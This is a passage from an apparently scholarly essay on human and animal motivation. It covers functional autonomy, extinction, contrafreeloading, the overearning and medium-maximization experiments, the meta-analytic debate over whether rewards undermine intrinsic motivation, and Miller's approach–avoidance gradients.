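The Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leontiev described a similar change in *Activity and Personality*. He used "motive" for what an activity is ultimately for and "goal" for what a person consciously aims at along the way. The two differ at first, but a goal can acquire a motivating force of its own and become a motive. He thought whole lives could change in this way. People begin by acting to satisfy their vital needs, but satisfying those needs can later become a means to the activity itself.

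### Which habits become motives?

McDougall had already objected to theories of this sort. If a means can become a motive through use, the skills people use most should be the strongest motives. But adults walk, talk and dress every day, usually for some further purpose.

Allport replied that a skill motivates people while they are still mastering it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but once walking and driving are easy, they do them only to get somewhere. A scientist or a craftsman never finishes learning, so the interest can last a lifetime. This explanation is plausible for science and crafts, but it doesn't fit some of Allport's other examples. A rat has presumably mastered cleaning its ears, and a miser isn't perfecting a skill by keeping his coins.

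Peter Bertocci asked in 1940 why some habits become motives while others remain habits. Without an answer, functional autonomy describes what has happened to the sailor but can't predict whether it will happen to another sailor. An experimenter could pay one group to practise a skill they can soon perfect and another to practise one they can always improve, then stop the pay and see who continues. If Allport's reply is right, more people should continue in the second group, even if both groups enjoyed practising equally at the start. If both groups continue equally, or people continue only with skills that matter to their self-image, Bertocci's question needs a different answer.

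### Slow extinction

In 1942 David McClelland suggested that supposedly autonomous motives are simply slow to extinguish. Extinction, the weakening of a learned behaviour when its reward stops, can take a long time, especially if the reward had come irregularly, as rewards in ordinary life usually do.

To decide between the two accounts, an observer would have to count how often a person acts without the old reward, because years alone may make little difference. Suppose each unpaid voyage reduced the sailor's longing by 5%. After 14 voyages, about half of it would be left. But the banker has stayed ashore, so he has made no unpaid voyages and his longing has had no chance to extinguish. If he bought a boat and his longing faded over the next few summers, McClelland would be right about him. If he still sailed eagerly after hundreds of trips, slow extinction would be a poor explanation.

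The same problem affects Allport's claim that a single frightening experience can produce a lifelong phobia. People with phobias usually avoid what they fear, so they seldom discover that it is harmless. Allport himself recommended driving again immediately after an accident, before the fear becomes established.

### A reward that is still there

A critic can always suggest that a present reward has replaced the old one. Perhaps the banker still sails eagerly because he enjoys the company at the yacht club. This objection is good when the critic names the reward, because an observer can then see what happens when that reward is absent. If a pianist stops practising as soon as she knows nobody will hear her, she was probably playing for an audience.

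If the critic says that the remaining reward is the enjoyment of playing, they concede Allport's main point, that the pianist once played for some other purpose and now wants to play for its own sake. Allport thought that egoism became a "useless redundancy" when stretched to cover such cases.

A critic could also say that the reward was there from the start. The sailor may have loved the sea on his first voyage, when he also needed the wages. In that case he always had two motives, and one remained when the other disappeared, just as the nurse's interest in intensive care would remain if her course no longer led to promotion. Allport's examples can't rule this out because nobody measured the earlier motives. A university could test it by assigning students to courses at random and recording their interest before, during and after. If students who began with no interest in a subject later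 studied it voluntarily more often than similar students assigned to other courses, the course would have produced a new motive.

### Where the new pull could come from

One possible explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding because it has regularly come before another reward. In the 1930s John Wolfe found that chimpanzees would work for poker chips they could exchange for grapes. Mill gave an early version of this idea when he explained that people love money because they associate it with what it buys.

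A conditioned reinforcer usually loses its power when the original reward stops following it, though this may take a long time. Conditioned reinforcement can therefore explain why a means is attractive, but not easily why it would stay attractive permanently. The miser doesn't show that the attraction can outlast the reward, since his coins still buy things whenever he wants. A better test would be whether he still treasured them after the government had withdrawn them from circulation and he had tried and failed to spend them.

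Animals sometimes work for food when the same food is freely available. In 1963 Glen Jensen trained rats to press a lever for pellets, then offered them a dish of free pellets as well. Many rats kept pressing for some of their food, and those that had earned more pellets in training generally pressed more. Researchers have since found similar behaviour, called contrafreeloading, in many species.

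The rats may have had a use for the lever, even though it seems to have become attractive apart from the food. Ian Inglis and colleagues argued in 1997 that animals work for some of their food to keep track of other sources, which would help if the free food ran out. Animals also tend to do less of this work when they are very hungry, which makes sense if gathering information can wait. An experimenter could test the explanation by keeping both sources completely predictable for a long time. Pressing should decline if the rats were pressing for information, but not if they had come to like pressing itself.

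Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed a different account in 2018, in which an activity feels worthwhile in itself to the extent that a person experiences the activity and its goal as one thing. They call this means–end fusion. Fusion is more likely when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when they are similar, when the activity achieves the goal immediately, and when it is closely tied to that one goal. Someone who runs to feel free, and feels free while running, is therefore more likely to find running worthwhile in itself than someone who runs to lower her blood pressure over several months.

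Running that is fused with the goal of feeling free should lose its appeal if the runner stops caring about that goal, whereas running that has become autonomous should keep its appeal. People may therefore say they do something for its own sake even though its appeal still depends on a goal. To distinguish fusion from autonomy, a researcher would have to make the goal less attractive without making the activity tiring or unpleasant.

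### Addiction and the levels of a decision

People with addictions often keep seeking a drug they say they no longer want. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, explain this with a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Their simulated decision-maker represents each choice at several levels, from an abstract plan at the top, such as brewing tea, down to individual movements, and estimates the choice's value separately at each level. The top level learns quickly because the whole plan counts as one step, and its estimate then helps train the level below.

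According to the model, dopamine carries these training signals from level to level in the brain. Addictive drugs also raise dopamine directly, so each level ends up with a higher value for the drug than the level above it. Suppose the drug is worth 10 at the top of a four-level hierarchy and each lower level adds 4, giving values of 10, 14, 18 and 22. If taking the drug then also brings a punishment of 16, the values eventually fall to −6, −2, 2 and 6. The value at the top is correctly negative, but the values at the two lowest levels are still positive and so still encourage taking the drug.

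The level with the most certain estimate controls what the decision-maker does. Early on this is usually the top level, but after long experience the lower levels become more certain and take over. The decision-maker then keeps seeking the drug even though its own planning favors avoiding it. Food doesn't produce this conflict because it doesn't add the bonus that the drug does. If food had a reward value of 10 and brought the same punishment, its estimated value would eventually fall to −6 at every level.

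Further experience won't remove the disagreement about the drug, so slow updating can't fully explain it. But the lower values still depend on the value at the top. In the example, a punishment of 23 would make all four lower values negative. The drug's value at the bottom comes partly from its value at the top and partly from an amount the drug adds chemically, which no goal explains.

Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with simulations of a single animal and show that their model fits an experiment by Ingo Willuhn and colleagues on rats that took cocaine for three weeks. Signals associated with the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum, but did so in an upper, outer part only after extensive training. The later response was absent when the researchers had damaged the lower part on the same side. This supports the idea that one region trains the other, but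 doesn't show that the two regions assigned different values to cocaine. The model also has some trouble explaining the ingenious new ways people find to get drugs, since its low-level values are attached to familiar movements.

### Points and ice cream

Earning ordinary rewards through something like points or money can also distort people's choices. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) define a medium as a token, worthless in itself, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. If people wanted the token only for what it would get them, adding one should not change their choices as long as the work and the prizes stayed the same.

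AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio, which is generally less popular. About three quarters chose the shorter task. A second group earned 60 points for the six-minute task or 100 points for the seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 points for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

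The points made the longer task look better than it was. Hsee and colleagues found that a medium can also make an uncertain prize seem certain, as when someone is sure of getting points but not of what the points will buy. It can hide diminishing returns too. If every hour of work earns another 100 points, the tenth hour may seem as worthwhile as the first even when the prizes hardly improve.

Some students may have inferred from the points that the 100-point ice cream was probably better than the 60-point one. They would then have been mistaken about the prize without caring about points. The researchers could test this by drawing the point values at random in front of the students. If the students still chose the longer task, the number itself would be affecting their choice.

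People also seem to care about numbers apart from what the numbers can buy. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the stated amount of a wage or price even when its real value stays the same. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, describe research on video games in which players were happier and keener to continue when their scores rose faster and faster (10, 20, 40, 80) than when they rose evenly (100, 200, 300). This was true even when the scores earned nothing, so the players can't have been overestimating a prize. They may have enjoyed the feeling of speeding up, in which case the score was a means to that feeling.

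### Earning chocolates nobody will eat

In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Jiao Zhang, Cindy Cai and Shirley Zhang tested whether people earn more than they can use. Their procedure, as quoted in Bownds (2013), had two five-minute phases. In the first, participants could relax and listen to piano music, or press a key that interrupted it with an unpleasant noise. Enough presses earned a chocolate, and the computer displayed the running total. In the second, they could eat what they had earned, but they knew in advance that they couldn't take leftovers home.

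Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that participants who needed 20 noises for each chocolate earned 10.7 on average but ate only 4.3, while those who needed 120 noises earned 2.5. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, the researchers also described the task to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would be satisfying, and the most common answer was four.

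Hsee and colleagues conclude that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, and so work about the same amount whatever the rate of pay. The averages imply that the high earners listened to at least 214 noises and the low earners to at least 300, so the high earners worked somewhat less. But the high earners needed only 86 noises to earn all the chocolates they ate.

A second experiment suggests that earning chocolates had not become an end in itself. Participants earned jokes and had to see all of them within three minutes, so each extra joke left less time to enjoy the others. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier afterwards. Someone who wanted to collect jokes for its own sake wouldn't have earned fewer because of that question. Participants seem to have earned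 most of the surplus because they weren't thinking about what the jokes were for.

In another experiment, some participants learned after earning 12 chocolates that they couldn't earn any more, while others could carry on earning. Everyone could still listen to the noise. Those who had reached a limit listened to less noise and more music, and reported being happier, so they evidently didn't enjoy the noise itself. Pressing the key was still a means to getting chocolates, but people had lost sight of getting chocolates as a means to eating them.

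The psychologist Andy Lattal rejects this interpretation in a post for the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, also called *Overearning*. He argues that people who keep working must be getting some reinforcement, and that the researchers failed to look for it. As a general principle, this can't be disproved, because any persistence counts as proof of a hidden reward. A specific version can be tested. For example, if the reward is watching the total rise, hiding the total should reduce the surplus. The earnings limit doesn't rule this out, since it stopped both the supply of chocolate and the rise in the total.

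Both sets of findings need replication. FORRT, which promotes reproducible research, lists attempts to repeat 38 other findings from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, where *Medium Maximization* appeared. The attempts failed in 24 cases, succeeded in seven and gave mixed results in seven. Researchers may be more likely to retest findings they doubt, so these figures aren't a fair estimate for the whole journal, but they are a reason for caution about the ice cream findings. Direct replications of the chocolate experiments are also hard to find. Chicago Booth Review quotes Hsee as suggesting only that the results may apply outside the laboratory.

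### What counts against derivation

Someone can keep pursuing a means that has become useless because she hasn't yet learned that it is useless, which experience should correct, or because she isn't thinking about its purpose, which a reminder should correct. She can also keep pursuing it because she now wants it for itself, and only in that case does her motive clearly no longer derive from a further end.

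Rats that kept taking the longer path for a time were probably slow to update. The people earning jokes mostly needed a reminder. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, addiction is a partial failure, because part of the drug's attraction never depended on any goal and remains after the person knows the drug is harmful. We can't yet tell from the ice-cream experiment whether people valued the points or misjudged the prize.

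Allport's mother and craftsman are the best candidates for a complete failure of the hierarchy of means and ends. They have had years to notice that their original purpose is gone, and they know what they give up for their devotion. Allport presents them as familiar types, not as people anyone had studied, but such people are common enough that it would be strange to deny they exist.

If the nurse kept taking extra shifts after her daughter had left school, her colleagues couldn't tell from the shifts alone which explanation was right. They could ask her how much money she needed. She might work out the figure and cut her hours, as the people earning jokes did. If she saw that she had enough and still wanted the money, but not for security, status or anything else it could bring, money would have become one of her ends.

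## Experiments on rewarding activities people already enjoy

Allport's sailor first went to sea for his wages and came to love the sea for itself. Psychologists have also studied the reverse case, in which an experimenter gives someone a further reason to do something she already does for its own sake. If motives simply add up, she should be more motivated while the new reason lasts and as motivated as before once it is gone.

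Suppose the nurse reads about intensive care in her spare time because she finds it interesting, and her motivation to read has a strength of 3. The hospital then starts paying her for each article she reads, which adds 4 and brings the total to 7. When the payments end, her motivation should return to 3. But in many experiments, people who have lost a reward of this kind do less of the activity than people who never had one, as if the nurse's interest had dropped to 2. Psychologists call this the undermining effect or the overjustification effect.

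### Paid puzzles and promised certificates

The American psychologist Edward Deci reported three early experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 students came to three sessions to work on Soma puzzles, in which the solver fits blocks together to match a picture. In the second session, 12 of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Deci then told them there was no money left to pay them for the third session. The other 12 never heard about payment.

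In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Most later experiments also used this "free-choice measure", which records how much people do an activity when they believe nobody is watching and they have nothing to gain by continuing.

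*Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Lavorata, 2013) reports that between the first and third sessions, the paid students' puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds, about a sixth of the break, relative to the change in the unpaid group. With so few students, this difference was only marginally significant.

Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, this team hardly got any faster, while an unpaid team of four continued to improve. The third experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money, and the praised students kept up their interest better than the others. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, admit that a leading journal would probably reject such small studies today, and that students may have felt they still had to perform during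 a free period in the middle of a session. In 1972 Deci moved the free period to the end and again found that students did fewer puzzles if he had paid them for solving puzzles, but not if he had paid them just for turning up.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) worked with nursery school children who especially liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew pictures in order to win a "Good Player" certificate. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group got nothing. When the pens reappeared in the classroom a week or two later, children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received the surprise. The certificate therefore reduced children's interest only when they had drawn in order to get it.

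Rewards can have a similar effect on helping. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that toddlers of about 20 months tried to help an adult nearly 90% of the time, for example by picking up something the adult had dropped. Each time they helped, some toddlers then received a cube that worked a jingling toy. These toddlers later helped less often than those who had received praise or no response.

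The free-choice measure can pick up motives other than wanting to do something for its own sake. A student who fears she did badly, for example, may keep working on a puzzle to prove to herself that she can do it. Many researchers therefore also ask people how interesting they found the activity. The two measures agree only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.35 across 17 experiments that reported one.

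### Why interest might fall

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett thought that people partly work out why they do something by observing their own behaviour. A child who has drawn for a certificate would conclude that she didn't draw for fun, and so draw less afterwards. They called this overjustification because the child had more reason to draw than she needed. Their account explains why surprise rewards do no harm, since the child can't have been drawing for a prize she didn't know about. However, young children don't seem to reason that one motive makes another less likely. Lepper later suggested that they learn a simpler rule, that adults offer rewards for things that are no fun, but even that seems a lot to expect of a toddler.

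Deci and Richard Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory holds that people's enjoyment of an activity depends on feeling competent and feeling that they are acting by choice. A reward can reduce their interest by making them feel controlled, or increase it by showing them that they are good at something. Praise usually makes people feel competent more than controlled, but the theory implies that it should reduce their interest when it puts pressure on them. Two experiments supported this. In one, students who heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" later showed less interest than students who learned only that they had scored well above average.

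Behaviourists, who explain actions by the rewards that have followed them, proposed several alternative explanations. People may have had enough of the activity for the moment, or unpaid puzzles may seem dull compared with paid ones. Alyce Dickinson suggested in 1989 that people give less approval to someone who is working for a reward, so that when the reward stops, she has neither the reward nor the approval. Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron argued in 1996 that people become helpless if they get the same reward however well they do. On their account, rewards for finishing a task or doing it well should not reduce interest, and may increase it.

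If rewards reduced people's interest only because they had had enough of the activity for the moment, the effect should wear off. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) compared experiments that measured children's interest immediately, within a week and after more than a week in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. The effect was no smaller after a delay, which is strong evidence that temporary boredom doesn't explain it. But nearly all the experiments with a delay involved children, so adults might recover sooner.

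The contrast explanation, that people lose interest because a reward has stopped, is harder to rule out. A simple version implies that people should also lose interest when praise stops, but they usually don't. A behaviourist could reply that praise leaves people knowing they are good at the activity, though this comes close to Deci and Ryan's explanation. The best evidence for cognitive evaluation theory comes from varying how an experimenter gives a reward. Ryan and others (1983) gave two groups the same payment for doing well, but in a pressuring way to only one. The pressured group showed less interest afterwards, although the same payment had stopped for both.

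### Brain responses to an unpaid success

In 2010 Kou Murayama and others looked for the effect in the brain. Inside a scanner, 28 participants in Japan played an enjoyable game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Half knew they would earn money for each success. The rest played without expecting money and then received a similar amount as a surprise. In a second session, nobody could earn money for success. Each session included a free period outside the scanner, when the people who had played for money played less than the others.

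During the first session, the striatum and midbrain, regions involved in processing rewards, were more active after success than after failure in both groups. In the second session, these regions were less active in people who had played for money than in the others. The less active these regions were, the less time a person tended to spend on the game when free to choose.

Ryan and colleagues treat these results as support for cognitive evaluation theory. The results do suggest that winning had become less rewarding, so the loss of interest did not appear only in self-reports. But the contrast account also implies that a success should seem less rewarding once it stops earning money. Brain scans of this sort can't easily separate the two explanations because money and interest seem to engage the same dopamine circuits, as *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort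 investment* notes.

### How grouping the studies changes the answer

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. In meta-analyses of the undermining effect, researchers usually express each result as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d were −0.40 for time spent on puzzles, about 66% of unrewarded people would have spent longer on them than the average rewarded person, assuming the times follow a bell curve.

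Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards do little harm to people's interest in an activity and that teachers had no reason to avoid them. Two years later, Eisenberger and Cameron regrouped the same studies and called the undermining effect largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan responded with their meta-analysis of 128 experiments, which found substantial harm. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, combined 142 laboratory experiments. The table gives each side's values of d for the free-choice measure.

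| Reward | Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Prize or money for working on the task | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Prize or money for finishing it | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Prize or money for doing it well | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| All rewards together | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.28 |

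The two sides agreed about praise and about paying people just for working on a task. Much of the public argument was about the average in the bottom row, which is the least informative row because it depends on which rewards researchers happened to study. If half of all experiments used praise and found an effect of 0.35, and half used money and found −0.35, the average would be zero even though both rewards had an effect.

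The choice of tasks matters too. Cameron and Pierce included tasks that experimenters had chosen for being boring. A reward can't much reduce an interest that hardly exists, and some early experiments found that rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks but increased it in dull ones. Leaving out the dull tasks makes sense for a study of things people want for their own sake, though a teacher whose pupils find spelling tedious has good reason to include them.

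Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) add in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that Cameron and Pierce had counted some measurements taken while people could still earn the reward, when both intrinsic and extrinsic motives were present. Cameron and Pierce had also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the later analysis.

In 1975 Arie Kruglanski and others found an effect of −0.87 when money was not a normal part of the task, but 3.09 when the task was a coin-tossing game in which it was. The combined figure of 1.10 describes neither case, and Deci and colleagues removed it as an outlier from their final estimate for that type of reward. The game is probably more fun when played for money because winning money is part of playing. This is close to Kruglanski's later idea that an activity can fuse with its goal.

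Deci and colleagues found the most harm when experimenters paid people less than the maximum for imperfect performance. The effect was −0.80 compared with unpaid people who got no feedback. But people who receive a reduced payment also learn that they did poorly. In three experiments where the unpaid group was told the same, payment made almost no difference (−0.03). Much of the apparent harm may therefore come from discouragement.

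Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with another meta-analysis that separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They still concluded that rewards are not generally harmful, and found that rewards linked to how well people perform do no damage or even help. But they also found that people lose interest in an enjoyable activity when they expect a prize or money that depends little on how well they do. By then both sides accepted that this effect happens, but they disagreed about how widely it applies and whether teachers should worry about it.

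### How secure is the effect?

The effects on reported interest are much smaller. Deci and colleagues found an effect of −0.15 for rewards for working on a task, −0.17 for finishing it once they had removed two outliers, and no effect for doing it well. Missing data may explain some of the gap between these and the free-choice results, since they entered an effect of zero for 26 of the 121 self-report results, compared with 8 of 150 free-choice results. Lehtivuori likewise found a small loss of reported interest from rewards for working on a task (−0.16), but a small gain from rewards for doing it well (0.11). Such small effects are a problem for the overjustification account, because if people lose interest by concluding that they don't much like the activity, they should presumably report liking it less.

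Researchers may also have left experiments unpublished when they found no effect. Deci and colleagues checked for this by including 20 studies from unpublished dissertations, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the published studies. Lehtivuori used only published articles, so his similar figures do little to settle the question. The two analyses also share many experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations.

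According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all of the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and many of the participants were preschool children. Most gave rewards in just one session. Deci and colleagues found only two suitable experiments with repeated rewards and an unrewarded comparison group. Both found small effects that weren't statistically significant, but they had only nine rewarded participants in total. The research therefore provides almost no evidence about the effects of being paid for years.

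Workplace studies cover longer periods but don't test quite the same thing. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of workers and found almost no correlation between performance pay and interest in the job (0.05). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where workers saw the pay as more controlling than informative. These workers were still being paid, whereas the laboratory effect appears after payment stops. People also choose their jobs, so those who dislike performance pay may already have left.

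*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), by Christopher Cerasoli and others, found another sign that incentives can crowd out interest. It combined 183 samples with more than 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and sports. People who were more interested in an activity performed better at it, whether or not they had an incentive, but this link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance. Interest was the better predictor of how well people did something, while incentives better predicted how much they did.

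This doesn't show that the incentives reduced anyone's interest. If a bonus makes both bored and fascinated salespeople call every customer on the list, interest will predict the number of calls poorly, even if the fascinated ones love their work as much as ever.

### Giving an end a further use

Lepper also found that an enjoyable activity can take the place of a prize. According to *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, when adults tell children that they must do one activity in order to do another, the first becomes less attractive and the second more so. Painting should therefore lose some of its appeal when it is the means to another activity, and gain some when another activity is the means to it.

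In the nurse's goal graph, adding an arrow from an activity to a reward can change how much the person wants the activity for itself, which counts against stability. Once the experimenter has withdrawn the reward, both groups know that solving more puzzles will earn them nothing, and both still have the puzzles in front of them. Their beliefs about means and ends are the same, but the group that used to earn money does fewer puzzles. The evidence for this effect is good when the activity is enjoyable and people earn the reward just for doing it, though the effect is modest. The nursery school children who had drawn for a certificate still spent some of their free time drawing.

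A defender of the hierarchy claim could use cognitive evaluation theory to argue that the students' terminal goals stayed the same. Perhaps the students never wanted to solve puzzles for their own sake, and wanted only to feel competent and free. Payment would have made the puzzles a poorer way to feel free, so the puzzles appealed to them less, just as a rat presses a lever less when it no longer wants the food.

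But a condition for enjoying an activity isn't necessarily its goal. Most people enjoy a novel less in an uncomfortable chair, but they don't read novels in order to sit comfortably. As with the claim that people want only enjoyment, we can ask whether they would accept another source of the same feelings. If the students who loved the puzzles before anyone paid them did them only to feel competent and free, they should have been just as happy with any other activity that made them feel equally competent and free.

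## Experiments on approach–avoidance conflict and ambivalence

A student who enjoys puzzles and earns money for solving them has two motives for doing the same thing. But often one motive draws a person towards something while another drives her away from it. The nurse may want her certificate but dread the oral exam. If she has a common scale, she can trade her dread at some rate against whatever she wants the certificate for, and she should take the exam whenever the certificate is worth the dread. Yet people in her position often put off deciding, or set out and then turn back. Psychologists have studied this behaviour in rats and people since the 1930s. A common scale can explain some of their results but may need additional assumptions to explain others.

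### Lewin's field of forces

The psychologist Kurt Lewin borrowed the idea of a field from physics. He pictured a person among things that attract or repel her, each exerting a force on what she does. Garcia-Guerrero, O'Hora and colleagues (2023), in *The action dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict during decision-making*, quote his definition of conflict as "the opposition of approximately equally strong field forces". The closer the forces are to equal, the longer the person stays undecided.

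Lewin distinguished three kinds of conflict, which *Hunger Cues Versus the Passage of Time* (Redd, 1966) illustrates with everyday cases. In an approach–approach conflict, a child wants both to go to the cinema and to go swimming with friends. In an avoidance–avoidance conflict, a child wants neither to go to school nor to spend the day at the dentist's. In an approach–avoidance conflict, a single thing both attracts and repels, as when a dog wants the steak on the table but fears punishment for taking it.

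Lewin thought that attraction and repulsion both grow as a person gets nearer to their source. A child who steps towards the cinema finds it more attractive and keeps going, whereas a child who steps towards the dentist becomes more reluctant and turns back. Lewin also thought that repulsion grows faster with nearness than attraction does, which would explain why someone might start towards something she both wants and fears, then stop at a safe distance.

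### Miller's gradients

The American psychologist Neal Miller turned these ideas into a theory he could test on rats. He trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, the rats afterwards tended to stop partway, and stopped farther from the food if the shock had been stronger. Miller (1951) explains this with five assumptions in *Comments on Theoretical Models*.

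1. An animal's tendency to approach a goal gets stronger as the animal gets nearer.
2. Its tendency to avoid something it fears also gets stronger as it gets nearer.
3. Avoidance rises more steeply with nearness than approach does.
4. A stronger drive, such as greater hunger or fear, raises the tendency at every distance.
5. When the two tendencies conflict, the animal acts on the stronger one.

Judson Brown tested the first four in 1948. He trained some rats to run to food and others to run away from a place where they had received shocks. Each rat wore a harness attached to a device that measured how hard the rat pulled when Brown stopped it. Both groups pulled harder the closer they were to the food or the feared place, but the frightened rats' pull changed more with distance. Hungrier rats pulled harder towards food, and rats that had received stronger shocks pulled harder to get away,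 both near the feared place and farther off.

Suppose a rat is in an alley 80 cm long with food at one end. When the rat is d centimetres from the food, its tendency to approach has strength 60 − 0.25d and its tendency to avoid has strength 100 − 1.25d. At the far end, approach is 40 and avoidance is zero, so the rat sets off. At 40 cm both tendencies are 50, and it stops. If greater hunger adds 20 to approach at every distance, the rat gets to within 20 cm, where both tendencies are 75. The extra motivation brings it closer to the food but also intensifies the conflict.

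Reducing fear has a milder effect. If avoidance falls by 20 at every distance, the rat again stops at 20 cm, but both tendencies are only 55. Miller and John Dollard used this reasoning to explain why psychotherapists do better to reduce a patient's fear than to urge the patient on. Fear at the stopping point still rises a little, from 50 to 55, because the rat is closer to what it fears. Miller thought this was why some patients become more anxious just after a therapist persuades them that there is less to fear. But a therapist can't measure a patient's distance from a goal the way an experimenter can measure a rat's, and Miller admitted that avoidance might not be the steeper tendency in every case he had extended the theory to.

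Miller attributed the difference in steepness to the sources of the two drives. Hunger arises inside the body, so it is about equally strong at both ends of the alley. Fear is learned, and the place where the rat received the shock arouses it most. Farther away, both the fear and the habit of running away are weaker. He and Edward Murray tested this by comparing rats that were only afraid with rats that were receiving shocks during the test. The rats that were only afraid pulled harder in the alley where they had been trained, but the rats receiving shocks pulled harder in an unfamiliar alley.

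Miller also treated similarity as a kind of nearness. Redd reports that Miller and Doris Kraeling set up an approach–avoidance conflict for rats in one alley, then tested them in alleys that were identical to it or different. Only 23% of the rats went all the way to the food in the identical alley, compared with 37% in a somewhat different alley and 70% in a very different one. These rats had learned to approach before they learned to avoid, so approach might have carried over better because it was the older habit. Murray and Miller therefore taught the two habits to separate groups, and avoidance still weakened more than approach did in new surroundings.

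### Problems with the rat experiments

The theory predicted that a rat torn between hunger and fear would move toward the food again if something reduced its fear more than its hunger. In 1951 John Conger found that such rats were more likely to return to the food after an injection of alcohol, and that alcohol weakened the pull of frightened rats more than that of hungry rats. But in 1966 Charles Noblin found that rats given alcohol ran in whichever direction they were facing when he put them down, regardless of what they had learned before, so a drunk rat that reaches the food may still be afraid.

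Another difficulty is how the two tendencies combine. If they subtract, the rat in the example should pull towards the food with a strength of 40 at the start of the alley, 20 at 60 cm and 5 at 45 cm. If the stronger tendency acts alone, as Miller's fifth assumption implies, the pull at the same points should rise from 40 to 45 and then to almost 49. Barclay Martin and others measured the pull in 1963 and found that rats pulled harder as they came closer to the crossing point. That supports Miller's assumption, which would make the switch from going forward to backing away quite abrupt.

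Redd's own experiments suggest that approach and avoidance are not independent. He set up a conflict in 36 rats and then kept some in their home cages for a time, either hungry or well fed. Both of these groups went without food for the last 24 hours before he returned them to the alley. The rats that had been kept hungry got over their fear of the alley in fewer trials, and a further experiment with 52 rats gave the same result. Redd proposes that the rats had come to fear hunger itself because they had always been hungry when shocked, and that being hungry safely in a cage weakened this association. If he is right, making a rat hungrier may raise both the approach and avoidance lines on Miller's graph, rather than approach alone.

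### People choosing between rewards and threats

In Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman (2011), *Miller (1944) revisited*, 291 people used a joystick to move towards desirable things or away from undesirable ones. In some trials, two desirable or two undesirable things conflicted, so no direction was correct. People moved more slowly when the conflict was between undesirable things. The researchers started timing only once people had begun to move, so a slow start can't explain the result. The first of the three experiments gave only partial support, which the researchers attribute to an inadequate method.

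Slowness shows that a choice is hard but not why. Lewin had an explanation, which the numbers from the alley can illustrate. Suppose someone is halfway between two attractive things 100 cm apart, and each pulls her with a strength of 47.5. If she drifts 10 cm towards one, its pull rises to 50 and the other's falls to 45, so she keeps moving towards it. If she is instead halfway between two things she fears, each pushes her away with a strength of 37.5. When she drifts 10 cm towards one, its push rises to 50 and the other's falls to 25, which sends her back to the middle.

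Enisman, Levy and Kleiman (2024), in *Hand Movement Trajectories Illustrate the Mechanism Underlying Kurt Lewin's Distinction*, looked for this pattern by tracking people's mouse movements as they chose. In five studies with 534 people, participants wavered more, and returned more often to the midpoint, when both options were bad than when both were good. These movements helped to explain how hard people found a choice, beyond what the usual measures of conflict strength explained. How much people wavered also depended on how close they had come to the options. The studies are good evidence for the process Lewin described, but they don't directly test Miller's case, in which the same thing both attracts and repels.

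Garcia-Guerrero and colleagues did test that case. In their first experiment, 67 students moved a computer mouse to "take" or "lose" between one and nine points. On a fifth of the trials, taking the points brought a 20% chance of a mild electric shock. Students who refused lost the points and had to do extra trials to make them up. For each student, the researchers estimated how many points made accepting and refusing the risk equally likely. The mouse's path was most roundabout when the offer was close to that number, as Lewin's account predicts.

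The estimate is a rate of exchange between points and shocks, which a common scale requires. But 23 of the students almost always took the points or almost always refused them, so the researchers couldn't find a number between one and nine for these students. Some may have barely noticed the shocks, while others may have found them too unpleasant to accept for nine points. A few might not have accepted them for any number of points. Larger rewards or stronger shocks would help tell these students apart.

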